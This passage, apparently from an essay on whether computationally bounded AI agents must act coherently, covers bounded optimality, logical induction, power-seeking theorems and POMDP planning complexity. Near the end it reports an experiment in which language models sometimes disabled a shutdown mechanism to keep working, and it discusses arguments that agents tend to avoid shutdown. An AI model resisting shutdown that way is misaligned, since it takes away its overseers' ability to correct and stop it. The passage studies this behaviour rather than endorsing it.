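These results all concern guarantees that hold for every menu, network or planning problem of some kind, and an AI system may not need such guarantees. Camara's *Tractable Choice* (2023) answers this objection with an example. Suppose a program solves 99% of problems in a minute and takes a year for the rest. An agent that can't wait a year could stop the program after a minute and choose a worse option if the program hasn't finished. This would be sensible and fast, but it would not be rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, because their axioms allow no exceptions. Camara therefore argues that people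 who object to worst-case analysis should ask for a more flexible definition of rationality rather than a different definition of tractability.

This is a good answer to economists who assume exact maximization. It is less effective against Yudkowsky, who concedes that real agents will be inconsistent and predicts only that people will not be able to foresee the large inconsistencies. An agent that chose perfectly 99% of the time would confirm his prediction if nobody could tell which problems made up the other 1%. The investor example is harder to reconcile with his prediction, because anyone who knows that an agent makes each decision in isolation, or uses the greedy method, can write down a menu on which it will do badly.

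Camara's theorems also require one program to handle every product menu of every size, so they don't limit what an agent does on any particular menu or finite set of menus. An agent facing a dozen decisions with two options each can compare all 4,096 combinations. The theorems become relevant when an agent makes hundreds of connected decisions and the connections follow no pattern that makes the problem easier. A system that manages a supply chain or a large research program might face problems like that, but the theorems don't show that it would.

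*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu 2026) helps locate the source of the difficulty by studying an agent that makes a single decision among a few options. The agent sees a signal and has the program that generates signals, but it must work out how likely each signal is in each state of the world. Suppose there are two states, each with a matching action that earns 4 in that state and 1 in the other, and a cautious action that always earns 3. An agent that ignores the signal and always takes the cautious action is guaranteed at least 75% of the best achievable payoff. If P ≠ NP, no efficient deterministic method can guarantee more than that after every signal, even if only two signals are possible, because the program may encode a hard logical formula.

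Liu attributes much of this difficulty to the requirement that the agent do well after every signal. If the agent only has to do well on average, and the number of possible signals is limited, it can run the program many times in each state, count how often each signal appears, and apply Bayes' rule to the counts. With enough runs, this gets arbitrarily close to the best payoff, with any desired level of confidence. But when there are too many possible signals to sample, a further standard conjecture implies that no efficient method can always beat ignoring the signal, even on average. An AI system that reads long documents faces that many possible signals, so it has to rely on the documents having some structure it can use.

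The trilemma also compares worst-case performance, whereas developers usually train AI systems to do well on average over some range of tasks. A consistent rule that fails badly on specially built menus might do well on ordinary ones, and training would then not tend to replace it. If the training tasks did contain many connected decisions, training would tend to favor a method that scored better, whether or not its choices fit a utility function.

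But the greedy investor is still trying to make money. An observer who modeled the investor as maximizing the square root of income would predict many of its choices correctly. Omohundro's reasons for expecting such an agent to seek resources and avoid being switched off would also apply almost unchanged. The investor is irrational under Camara's theorems because its choices fit no utility function exactly, and Camara takes this as evidence that the usual definition of rationality needs alternatives.

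## The case that limited computation changes the form of coherence

One alternative is to judge an agent by how well it does with the computing power it has. By this standard, a chess program that plays a decent move within its time limit can be fully rational, while one that finds the perfect move an hour too late is not. The agent's program as a whole should be optimal, but its individual choices need not fit any utility function.

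### From Simon and Good to optimal programs

The economist Herbert Simon pointed out that real decision-makers have limited time and ability to deliberate, and proposed the study of "bounded rationality". Much of his work concerned satisficing, in which an agent sets an aspiration level and searches until it finds an option that meets it. For example, someone packing a bag might accept any selection worth at least 300. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, credit this work with describing how people and organizations behave, but find no general method in it for designing a bounded agent.

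In 1971 the mathematician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary expected-utility maximization, which he called type I rationality, from type II rationality, which also takes into account the time and effort of deliberation. In a chess game with a time limit for each move, a type II agent would examine whichever positions lead it to the best move it can find before the limit. But working out which positions to examine also takes computation, often more than choosing the move does. If type II rationality is applied to one decision at a time, it leaves out this extra computation.

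Russell and Subramanian avoid the problem by comparing whole programs. Let M be a machine and L the set of all programs that it can run. Let E be a set of environments, each with a probability, and let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of what happens when program l runs on M. A program is bounded-optimal if it is

l* = argmax over l in L of V(l, M, E),

that is, if no other program that the machine can run has a higher expected utility. Perfect rationality uses the same formula but maximizes over every possible mapping from observations to actions, including those that no program could carry out in time. Time matters because the environment keeps changing while the program runs.

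A chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any of 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. A program that searched every line of play to the end would choose perfect moves but run out of time and lose. Because the number of programs is finite, at least one must have the highest expected score against a given group of opponents under tournament rules. Such a program is bounded-optimal, even if nobody knows which one it is.

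### Optimal programs with inconsistent choices

Suppose a machine has one second to pack each bag, and a late bag is worth nothing. The machine can check a billion selections per second, and it can run either of two programs:

- The careful program tries every selection. This takes about a microsecond for 10 items and 18 minutes for 40.
- The quick program adds items in order of value per unit of weight. It always finishes in time and, let us assume, averages 90% of the best possible value for bags of either size.

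If half the bags have 10 items and half have 40, the careful program averages 50% of the best value, so the quick program is better. If 95% of the bags have 10 items, the careful program averages 95% and the quick program 90%. On a machine 2,000 times faster, the careful program packs 40 items in 0.55 seconds and does better for any mixture of the two sizes. So which program is rational depends on both the machine and the environment.

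The quick program chooses inconsistently if it compares totals when offered two complete bags. Like the shopper in the earlier example, it packs the bag worth 322 but prefers the one worth 375 when offered both. It would be consistent if it stuck with the bag worth 322, but it would then lose 53. Replacing it with the careful program would also remove the inconsistency, but the careful program would miss the deadline on every large bag. A third program that counts the items and then runs whichever method suits that number would average 95%, but it would still choose inconsistently among large bags.

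Someone who chooses between programs by expected utility is choosing coherently, because their ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms even if the chosen program violates them. Camara's greedy investor is a similar case, since its inconsistent method has a better guarantee than any quick, consistent one.

An unknown deadline adds another kind of apparent inconsistency. Russell and Subramanian describe three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a known deadline of 6 seconds, the best program simply runs the 5-second procedure. Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing, so running it alone is worth 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one is worth

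0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25,

because the deadline has a 50% chance of falling between the two results and a 30% chance of falling after both. (Running the 5-second procedure alone is worth the same.) The two-step program may give different answers to the same question depending on when the deadline arrives, and an observer who ignored the clock would find this erratic.

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a mail sorter that had to read each zip code before the next letter arrived. At about six letters per minute, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network, on the same hardware.

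### How long to think

To spend the right amount of time on a decision, an agent has to estimate the value of thinking longer. That estimate also takes time, so the agent should first decide how long to spend on it, and so on without end.

Bounded optimality stops this regress by scoring finished programs on their results, so a program's rule for choosing what to compute needs no further justification. Any time the program spends reasoning about its own computations counts toward the same time limit as the rest of its work. A chess program that spends most of its time planning its search will lose to one that follows a crude rule, such as always stopping after searching six moves ahead.

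However, someone still has to find the program, so the regress may just move to the designer. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, note that designing a bounded-optimal agent is hard in general. But a single search by the designer can serve the agent for many decisions, and training can also help find the program. Russell and Subramanian prove that, for agents that run a simple sequence of procedures, a learning algorithm can come close to the bounded-optimal program with high probability. The loss is at most ε + 2ε′, where ε is the shortfall of the learned procedures and ε′ is the error in estimating their quality. They expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve when the agent can choose from a wider range of programs.

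Another reply is that an agent can do nearly as well without deciding in advance how long to think. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then for 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and keeps the best answer so far. With the three procedures above, it does nothing at first, then runs the 2-second procedure twice and the 7-second one once. On a machine four times as fast, the agent has an answer worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, the two-step program has an answer worth 0.2 after 2 seconds and one worth 0.5 after 7. The doubling schedule is therefore ahead at every moment, but it needs the faster machine.

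Russell and Subramanian build a weaker standard on this idea. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor k, it does at least as well in the worst case as any other program does on the original machine, for all sufficiently complex environments. The standard is useful only if k is not enormous.

An agent following the doubling schedule still needs a signal to stop. If it can detect the deadline when it arrives, it can stop then. If delay instead reduces the value of the result at a steady rate, the agent needs a target quality, much like Simon's aspiration level. The problem also arises in practice. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, lists runaway resource consumption among the recurring failures of deployed AI agents.

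### Beliefs as prices

Unlike bounded optimality, ordinary probability theory sets a separate standard for an agent's beliefs, but a bounded agent cannot meet that standard. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. Then every true statement implies that it is a 7, including "1 + 1 = 2", so a perfectly coherent agent must be as certain of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who has not computed the digit would do better to give a 7 a probability of 10%.

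*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) concludes that probabilities computed with limited resources cannot be expected to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation. I. J. Good called such estimates "dynamic probabilities" in 1977.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, propose a weaker requirement. They treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a market, which works as follows:

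1. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. On day n, the agent sets a price for every share. A price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%.
2. A slow theorem prover adds to a public list of proved statements each day.
3. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at the agent's prices. On day n, a trader may compute for a time that is at most polynomial in n.
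4. After each day's trading, the value of a trader's holdings depends on which statements are true. Each assignment of true and false that is logically consistent with the theorems proved so far gives one possible value.
5. A trader exploits the agent if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed limit but rise without limit.

An agent is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind can exploit it. An agent that always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, for example, is exploitable. Suppose the theorem prover reaches the statement on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day risks at most $5 before then. Afterward, every share is worth $1, and the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day forever.

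Traders can also profit from inconsistencies without knowing what is true. In an earlier example, an agent gave A a probability of 30% and "A and B" a probability of 60%. If it assigns both probabilities on the same day, a trader can sell a share of "A and B" for 60 cents and buy a share of A for 30. If both statements are true, the two payments cancel. If only A is true, the trader gains another dollar, and if A is false, neither share pays. The trader makes at least 30 cents in every case.

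Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists by constructing one. Their algorithm lists all the permitted traders, gives each a budget that limits its possible losses, and combines them into one large trader in which later entries on the list carry less weight. Each day, it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

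Such prices exist because the definition requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. Without this condition, no price would balance the market for a statement such as "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today", because traders would all buy it below 50 cents and all sell it at 50 cents or above. If their orders change gradually from buying to selling, there is a price at which they do neither.

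### What logical induction secures, and when

The price of every statement converges, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices form a coherent probability distribution, in which theorems have probability 1, contradictions have 0, and no statement is more probable than one it implies.

Logical inductors also learn patterns before they can prove the individual cases. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does, and it takes longer and longer to run as its input n grows. The statement "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down for each n but may take centuries to prove by running the program. After some point, a logical inductor gives the nth statement a probability close to 1 by day n. If no efficient method predicts remote digits of π, a logical inductor also learns to give each possible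 digit a probability of about 10%.

Levine suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program could use prices like these to estimate whether the program will cooperate, before the agent has found a proof either way.

None of this restricts an agent's beliefs on any particular day. Changing the prices on a finite number of days does not stop an agent from being a logical inductor, so the definition allows any prices for the first million days.

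Also, no algorithm can compute a deadline by which the prices must become accurate. Suppose one could compute, for each provable statement and each margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. We could then decide whether any given statement is provable by searching for a proof while also checking the statement's price after the computed days, for smaller and smaller margins. If the statement is provable, the search finds a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so at some margin the price falls short after the computed day, which shows that no proof exists. But no algorithm can decide provability for every statement.

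The algorithm is also extremely slow, and it cannot focus on the questions that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues intend it as a theoretical model, not for practical use. However, the limit on the traders' computation is adjustable. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same criterion, treats polynomial time as one possible limit. Under a stricter limit, the agent learns fewer patterns but needs less computation.

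### Learning which advice to follow

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but makes no decisions. Using these probabilities to maximize expected utility is difficult because it raises the question of what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore propose a criterion that applies directly to choices. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and estimates each reward before receiving it.

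The agent draws on a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a certain reward. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good reason to ignore it. It must test the hypothesis repeatedly by following its advice, and the total reward in those tests must fall further and further behind the total promised.

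Suppose that at each step the agent can take a guaranteed payment x, which varies from step to step, or bet on a remote binary digit of π that it can't predict. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. One hypothesis always recommends the guaranteed payment and predicts a reward of exactly x. This prediction is always right, so the agent's estimate of its reward must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and predicts 0.49. The bet earns 0.5 on average, so the agent can't keep ignoring this hypothesis either. Similar hypotheses that predict 0.499, 0.4999 and so on push the estimate up to at least 0.5.

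The agent's estimate is now at least the larger of x and 0.5, and the first condition requires its average reward to keep up with its estimates. It can do this only by taking the payment when x is above 0.5 and betting when x is below 0.5, with increasingly rare exceptions. The agent eventually treats an unpredictable digit as a fair coin, although the digit is a fixed mathematical fact.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it holds. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, for example 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so none is shut out forever, but the total paid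 per round shrinks to zero. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

The criterion gives some protection against exploitation. If one option at each step has a guaranteed reward that an efficient program can identify, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those guarantees, so it cannot keep losing money to someone whose offers it could refuse.

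But the agent tries to maximize only the reward for the current decision, so the theory does not cover plans that give up reward early to gain more later, which are the main difficulty in a POMDP. The theory also does not settle any single choice. An agent offered one choice between a bet on a digit of π and a certain reward of 0.6 may take the bet and still meet the criterion. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could prescribe the best use of, say, ten hours of computing for every problem.

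Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents for AI alignment, makes computational feasibility a requirement for any such theory. AIXI does not meet this requirement because no program can compute its choices. Bounded optimality meets it in one sense, since the machine can run the optimal program by definition, but finding that program may be infeasible. Learning criteria like the one above come closer because they include a procedure for building the agent, but they guarantee good behavior only in the limit.

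### Conclusions that do not require optimality

Some predictions about advanced AI may hold without a settled standard of rationality. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extend earlier theorems about optimal policies to a much wider range of decision rules. They call a rule retargetable if changing its parameters, such as the utilities of outcomes, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

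Suppose a robot can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then reach any of three others. There are 24 ways to assign the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the four outcomes. A robot that maximizes utility accepts shutdown in the 6 cases where that outcome has utility 3, and stays on in the other 18. A robot that minimizes utility also accepts shutdown in 6 cases and stays on in 18.

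A satisficing robot that picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 2 is certain to stay on in 12 cases and has an even chance of staying on in the other 12. The tendency to stay on therefore comes from the larger number of outcomes available to a running robot and a decision rule that can be directed at any of them, rather than from choosing well. The argument does not apply to a robot that always accepts shutdown, whatever the utilities, because that robot is not retargetable.

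The argument is weakest where it moves from counting cases to predicting what a real system will do, because developers don't assign utilities at random and can deliberately reward a system for accepting shutdown. The count also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. If shutdown on each of four different days counts as a separate outcome, a robot that maximizes utility accepts shutdown in 4/7 of the possible assignments. Computational limits also matter, because an outcome adds to the tendency to stay on only if the agent can find a way to reach it. In this example, the tendency disappears if the routes to two of the three outcomes that require staying on are too hard to find.

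Some direct evidence suggests that a system can resist shutdown without being an optimal planner. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models worked through a series of tasks and were warned that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism and continued working. The experiment supports Omohundro's prediction about behavior but does not show that the models had stable preferences about being switched off.

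Predicting specific choices takes more assumptions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a new environment from its behavior in a familiar one. The paper assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility under an internal model of the world, and that this model is right about the effects of the agent's decisions in the familiar environment.

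In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. (The labels here are simplified.) Treatment 1 works for all of the 40% of patients with normal blood pressure, and treatment 0 works for half of them. The AI's new patients all take a second drug that makes their blood pressure normal. For the 60% whose blood pressure would not be normal without that drug, the old data do not show how either treatment would work with it. In the AI's model, the advantage of treatment 1 could be as low as 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 or as high as 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

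If 90% of patients had normal blood pressure to begin with, the lowest possible advantage would be 0.9 − 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35, and the observer could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. This would be true even if the AI were only guaranteed to choose an option within 0.3 of the best one according to its own model. If it could fall short by 0.4, either choice would be possible again.

An approximate maximizer is therefore predictable when its errors are smaller than the differences between its options. For hard planning problems, no known efficient method guarantees small errors in general, so an observer would have to estimate the agent's errors from its record on similar problems. That record may be a poor guide if the new problems are harder.

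### Whether a bounded standard excludes anything

The main objection to this approach is that "coherent for its resources" may fit any behavior. Shah's observation that every behavior maximizes some utility function still applies, and the observer can now also adjust the agent's assumed computational limits. Any program is bounded-optimal for a machine that can run only that program. If a passenger spends $150 on taxis and ends up where they started, a defender can say that noticing the mistake would have taken thought worth more than $150.

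Fixing the machine, the environment and the utility function removes this freedom. Bounded optimality then excludes all but the best programs, although people may be unable to identify them. The developers of a real AI system know its hardware, but they are much less certain what situations it will meet and what utility function describes its goals.

Even rough estimates of the computation required show that limited computing power can't excuse some failures. There are 323,400 possible three-leg round trips among 100 cities, and an ordinary computer can check them all in a fraction of a second. A lack of computing power therefore would not explain why an advanced AI system kept paying for such trips, though it could explain why the system failed to find the best policy for a large POMDP. This supports the limited version of Yudkowsky's claim, which concerns waste that is easy to see and takes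 little computation to remove, but it leaves open all the cases between these extremes.

The learning theories do not fill that gap. They allow any behavior over a finite period, and even in the limit they may allow many different behaviors. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two boundedly rational inductive agents can settle into mutual cooperation, or come arbitrarily close to any other pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself. Knowing that both agents meet the criterion is therefore not enough to predict whether they will cooperate.

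*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* notes that logical induction lacks both upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do and estimates of how much computation it needs for a given task. With such estimates, researchers could work out which inconsistencies a system of a given size should already have eliminated, and check whether it has.

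## Whether realistic problems are easier than the worst case

In the game that makes planning PSPACE-hard, the process hides one clause of a formula, and the agent doesn't learn which one until it is too late to matter. Other hardness proofs give the agent even less information. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) point out in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that the simpler of the 1987 reductions gives the agent no signals about the state. Most real planners get more information than this. A robot has cameras, and a doctor can order another test. If every step brings some information, planning may be much easier than in the worst case.

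### Observable problems and short memories

Golowich and colleagues make "some information" precise by comparing beliefs with the signals they predict. Take any two beliefs b and b′, and add up the differences between the probabilities they give to each state. Then do the same for the probabilities of each signal. A POMDP is γ-observable if the second total is always at least γ times the first:

Σₒ |P(o | b) − P(o | b′)| ≥ γ · Σₛ |b(s) − b′(s)|

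If γ = 1, the signals predicted by two beliefs always differ as much as the beliefs themselves, as they do when the agent can see the state. If the condition fails for every positive γ, two different beliefs can predict exactly the same signals. Listening for the tiger with 85% accuracy gives γ = 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 0.5. The condition does not restrict how the state changes, which is useful because a designer can often install a better sensor but can't change the course of a disease.

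An initial mistake matters less as informative signals accumulate. Suppose the tiger is on the left and two people are listening. One starts with no opinion, while the other is 95% sure that the tiger is on the right. Once they have heard three more "left" signals than "right" signals, the first listener believes there is a 0.5% chance that the tiger is on the right, and the second believes there is a 9% chance. When the difference is five signals, these probabilities fall to 0.02% and 0.3%.

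Golowich and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every observable POMDP, even if the state keeps changing. If an agent replaces its belief with a uniform one, then after t more steps the expected gap between its belief and the correct one is at most about S(1 − cγ⁴)^t, where S is the number of states and c is a constant. The bound holds only on average because a misleading signal can temporarily widen the gap.

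An agent can therefore plan well while remembering only its last L actions and signals. The planner works backward from the final step, as it would for a visible state, but it uses these short histories in place of states. For each one, it computes the belief of an agent that knew nothing when the short history began. Because errors fade exponentially, L only has to grow with the logarithm of the problem's size. With A actions, O signals and a horizon of H steps, the planner finds a policy within ε of the optimum in time

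H · (OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴),

where C is another constant. For a fixed γ, this is quasipolynomial time, meaning that the exponent grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. The result also limits how complicated a good policy has to be. For POMDPs in general, Golowich and colleagues show that even near-optimal policies may have no description of quasipolynomial length, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

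Quasipolynomial time is far better than exponential time, but it can still be impractical. At a billion operations per second, n^(log₂ n) operations take about five hours for n = 100, compared with 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ. For n = 1,000, they take about 25 trillion years. The constants also matter, because c is 2^(−40) in the detailed proof. With γ = 0.5 and 100 states, guaranteeing an expected error of 0.01 therefore takes a memory of about 1.6 × 10^14 steps. The two listeners needed only a handful of signals, so beliefs can converge much faster than the proof guarantees.

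Observability also requires more than clearly different signals from each pair of states. Golowich and colleagues show with a counterexample that this weaker condition doesn't always make planning easy. Suppose the hidden clause comes in two versions, and the process picks a version at random at every step. One version sends a random signal from one half of a list, the other sends one from the other half, and the list is divided differently for each clause. Any two states then send noticeably different signals. Yet each clause, averaged over its two versions, sends every signal equally often, so the agent still learns nothing from the signals about which clause is hidden, and a sufficiently accurate planner could solve 3-SAT.

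### The lower bound after the fall of ETH

Golowich and colleagues also showed that, assuming ETH, no algorithm can plan much faster in observable POMDPs. Their proof repeats the game of hidden clauses many times. In each round, the process hides a random clause and the agent sets all n variables, several at a time. At each step, a sensor reveals the hidden clause with probability γ. An agent that sees the clause early enough can easily satisfy it. But a round lasts only √(n/γ) steps, so with probability roughly e^(−√(γn)) the sensor never reveals the clause. The agent must then set the variables without knowing the clause, and if the formula has no solution, the agent fails with probability at least 1 divided by the number of clauses.

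With enough rounds, the agent's best chance of passing all of them is 100% if the formula has a solution and at most 50% if it doesn't. This takes roughly e^(2√(γn)) rounds, up to a polynomial factor. If K is the size of the resulting POMDP, log K therefore grows as √(γn), and a planner that took time K^o(log K/γ) would solve 3-SAT in time 2^o(n). That would have contradicted ETH before October 2026, but algorithms that fast now exist.

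A weaker assumption restores almost the same bound. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. For 3-SAT, it amounts to the claim that no algorithm runs in time 2^(n^(1−δ)) for any fixed δ > 0. The new algorithms do not refute it, because their exponent, n log log n / √log n, eventually exceeds n^(1−δ) for every fixed δ > 0.

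Setting γ to 0.5 in the game above makes log K grow as √n. A planner that took time K^((log K)^(1−δ)) would then solve 3-SAT in time 2^O(n^(1−δ/2)), which the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out. If the hypothesis is true, planning in observable POMDPs needs more than polynomial time, and the known algorithms are close to the best possible. Assuming only that P ≠ NP is not enough for this conclusion, because the POMDP in the proof is too large to write down in polynomial time.

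### Decodable problems

Another approach relies on the moments when the agent learns the state exactly. Suppose that at each step a sensor has a 50% chance of showing the state and is otherwise blank. Each time it shows the state, earlier history becomes irrelevant, so the agent only has to remember the last state it saw and what it has done since. That record is usually short, because the chance of ten blanks in a row is 1 in 1,024.

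The chance of 17 blanks in a row anywhere in 100 steps is less than 100 × 0.5^17, or 0.08%. In a problem with ten states and two actions, a planner that ignores this possibility has to consider about 1.3 million situations at each step, which a laptop can do. Longer horizons add little to the memory required, since over a million steps the planner gets about the same assurance by allowing for runs of up to 29 blanks.

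These gains require the planner to accept a small loss. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) proves that exact planning is still NP-hard with this sensor, because an exactly optimal policy must make the best choices even in the unlikely case that the agent never sees the state. If the sensor gives other informative signals instead of blanks, exact planning is PSPACE-hard. But over 100 steps, the chance of never seeing the state is about 1 in 10^30, so mistakes in that case matter only if the stakes are extremely large.

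A real sensor rarely marks its correct readings. Dobson and colleagues extend the idea to sensors that don't, using a condition they call decodability. Consider a rule that guesses the state from the latest signal alone, and let D(s | o) be the probability that it guesses s after signal o. The POMDP is ρ-decodable if some such rule is right with a probability of at least ρ whatever the state is:

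Σₒ O(o | s) D(s | o) ≥ ρ for every state s

Guessing the side from which the tiger seems to growl gives ρ = 0.85. In the row of four squares where only the goal looks different, the best rule is to guess the goal when the signal shows it and otherwise guess one of the other three squares at random, so ρ = 1/3. This problem is not observable, because an agent that is sure it's in square 1 expects the same signal as one that is sure it's in square 2. Observability requires at least as many signals as states, but decodability does not. For example, a building with thousands of rooms is 1/3-decodable if each room looks like at most two others.

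But every γ-observable POMDP is at least γ²/9-decodable, so decodability is the strictly weaker condition. It is also easier to check. The requirements on D are linear, so linear programming finds the best rule and the largest possible ρ in polynomial time, whereas finding the largest γ for which a sensor is observable is NP-hard.

The planner of Dobson and colleagues uses the guesses as follows:

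1. After each signal, it applies the rule and records the guess.
2. It imagines that a hidden coin, which comes up heads with probability ρ/2, is tossed at each step. On heads, the guess is certain to be right. On tails, the signal and the guess are ordinary noisy evidence. The probabilities on tails can always be chosen so that the whole process matches the real sensor.
3. If the planner knew when the last heads occurred, it could start from that guess and apply Bayes' rule to everything since. As it doesn't know, it keeps a probability for each of the last L steps.
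4. It rounds these probabilities to a grid and finds the best action for every combination of rounded probabilities and recent history, working backward from the final step.

Unlike the planner for observable problems, this one does not need old information to fade. Suppose an agent is in one of two identical rooms, never leaves it, and has good reason to be 90% sure that it is in the first. No later signal helps it tell the rooms apart, so it should still be 90% sure after a thousand steps. An agent that remembered only its recent signals would go back to 50%. The planner's guesses here are no better than coin tosses, but it keeps the old information by giving more weight to the steps on which it guessed the first room.

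A memory of L = (2/ρ) log(4H²/ε) steps is enough to come within ε of the optimum when each reward is between 0 and 1. The running time is at most

poly(input size) · (C₁AOSH/ε)^(C₂ log(C₃H/ε)/ρ)

for some constants C₁, C₂ and C₃. For a fixed ρ this is again quasipolynomial. While it acts, the agent has to store only about (log K)² bits, up to a constant factor, if the numbers of states, actions, signals and steps are all at most K.

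This planner is not practical in its present form either. With ρ = 0.5, a horizon of 100 and an error of 0.1, L is 52. For ten states, ten signals and two actions, each remembered step has 200 possible combinations of action, signal and guess, so there are about 10^120 possible recent histories. The running time also depends heavily on ρ. Every POMDP is 1/S-decodable by random guessing, but with ρ = 1/S the exponent is proportional to the number of states, so the running time is again exponential.

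### Problems with few reachable beliefs

Planning can also be easy when signals are poor, as long as the agent can reach only a few substantially different beliefs. *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?* (Hsu, Lee and Rong, 2007) measures how varied these beliefs are by the covering number, the smallest number of balls of a given size that together contain every belief the agent could reach from its starting point. The paper shows that a planner can find a near-optimal policy in time polynomial in this number.

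In the tiger problem, an agent's belief depends only on how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. The probabilities it can reach for "left" are therefore 0.5, 0.85, 0.97, 0.995 and so on, along with one minus each of these values. Seven intervals that extend 0.01 on either side of their centers cover all of them, since the values for differences of three or more are very close together. Covering every probability from 0 to 1 would take 50 intervals. The gap between these two counts is much larger when there are many states. Hsu and colleagues list several features that keep the covering number small, including parts of the state that the agent can see and beliefs that rule out all but a few states.

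*Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning* found that the covering number predicted difficulty far better than the number of states did on several small benchmark problems. But observability does not guarantee a small covering number. Golowich and colleagues give an example of an observable POMDP whose reachable beliefs take exponentially many balls to cover. Their planner still works in this case because it only has to be accurate on average, and most of those beliefs are very unlikely to occur.

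Hsu and colleagues show that near-optimal planning is NP-hard even if the beliefs that an optimal policy reaches have a small covering number. To ignore beliefs that only a bad policy would reach, as a chess player can ignore many positions that follow from blunders, the planner has to know which beliefs an optimal policy reaches. If it is given a suitable set of them, it can find a near-optimal policy in polynomial time. Training might supply an AI system with something like that set, at least for situations similar to those in its training, although the theorem does not show that training can find it.

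### Goals without a deadline

Madani and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always estimate, even roughly, an agent's best chance of ever reaching a goal. In *Revealing POMDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) proved that an algorithm can estimate this chance to within any given margin, in exponential time, if the agent has some probability, however small, of learning the exact state each time the state changes.

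The result also covers goals that span an infinite future, such as a robot bumping into walls only finitely many times. For POMDPs in general, even the question of whether any policy can achieve such a goal with probability 1 is undecidable.

Planners with unlimited time usually have no limit on how far ahead they need to look, but the proof provides one. Asadi and colleagues consider an agent that chooses at random among the actions that keep its best chance of success as high as it was. They show that, within some fixed number of steps, this agent has at least some fixed chance q of learning that it has reached the goal or can no longer reach it. If q is 1%, the chance that the agent has learned neither after 1,000 such periods is about 0.004%, so the planner can ignore everything later.

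This theorem holds even if a sensor reveals the state only once in a million steps. Such a sensor would be little help to an agent with a deadline, though, and algorithms that take exponential time are impractical for large problems.

### A practical solver

Software that people use for large POMDPs generally relies on neither decodability nor a small covering number. One well-known example is POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness introduced in 2010. It represents the agent's belief by a collection of sample states and needs only a simulator of the problem. To choose an action, it does the following:

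1. It draws a state from the collection and simulates one possible future.
2. At each simulated step, it picks the action with the highest average result so far, plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.
3. When it reaches a sequence of actions and signals that it has not met before, it continues with random actions. It then adds the total reward to the averages along the path.
4. After thousands of simulations, it takes the action with the best average.

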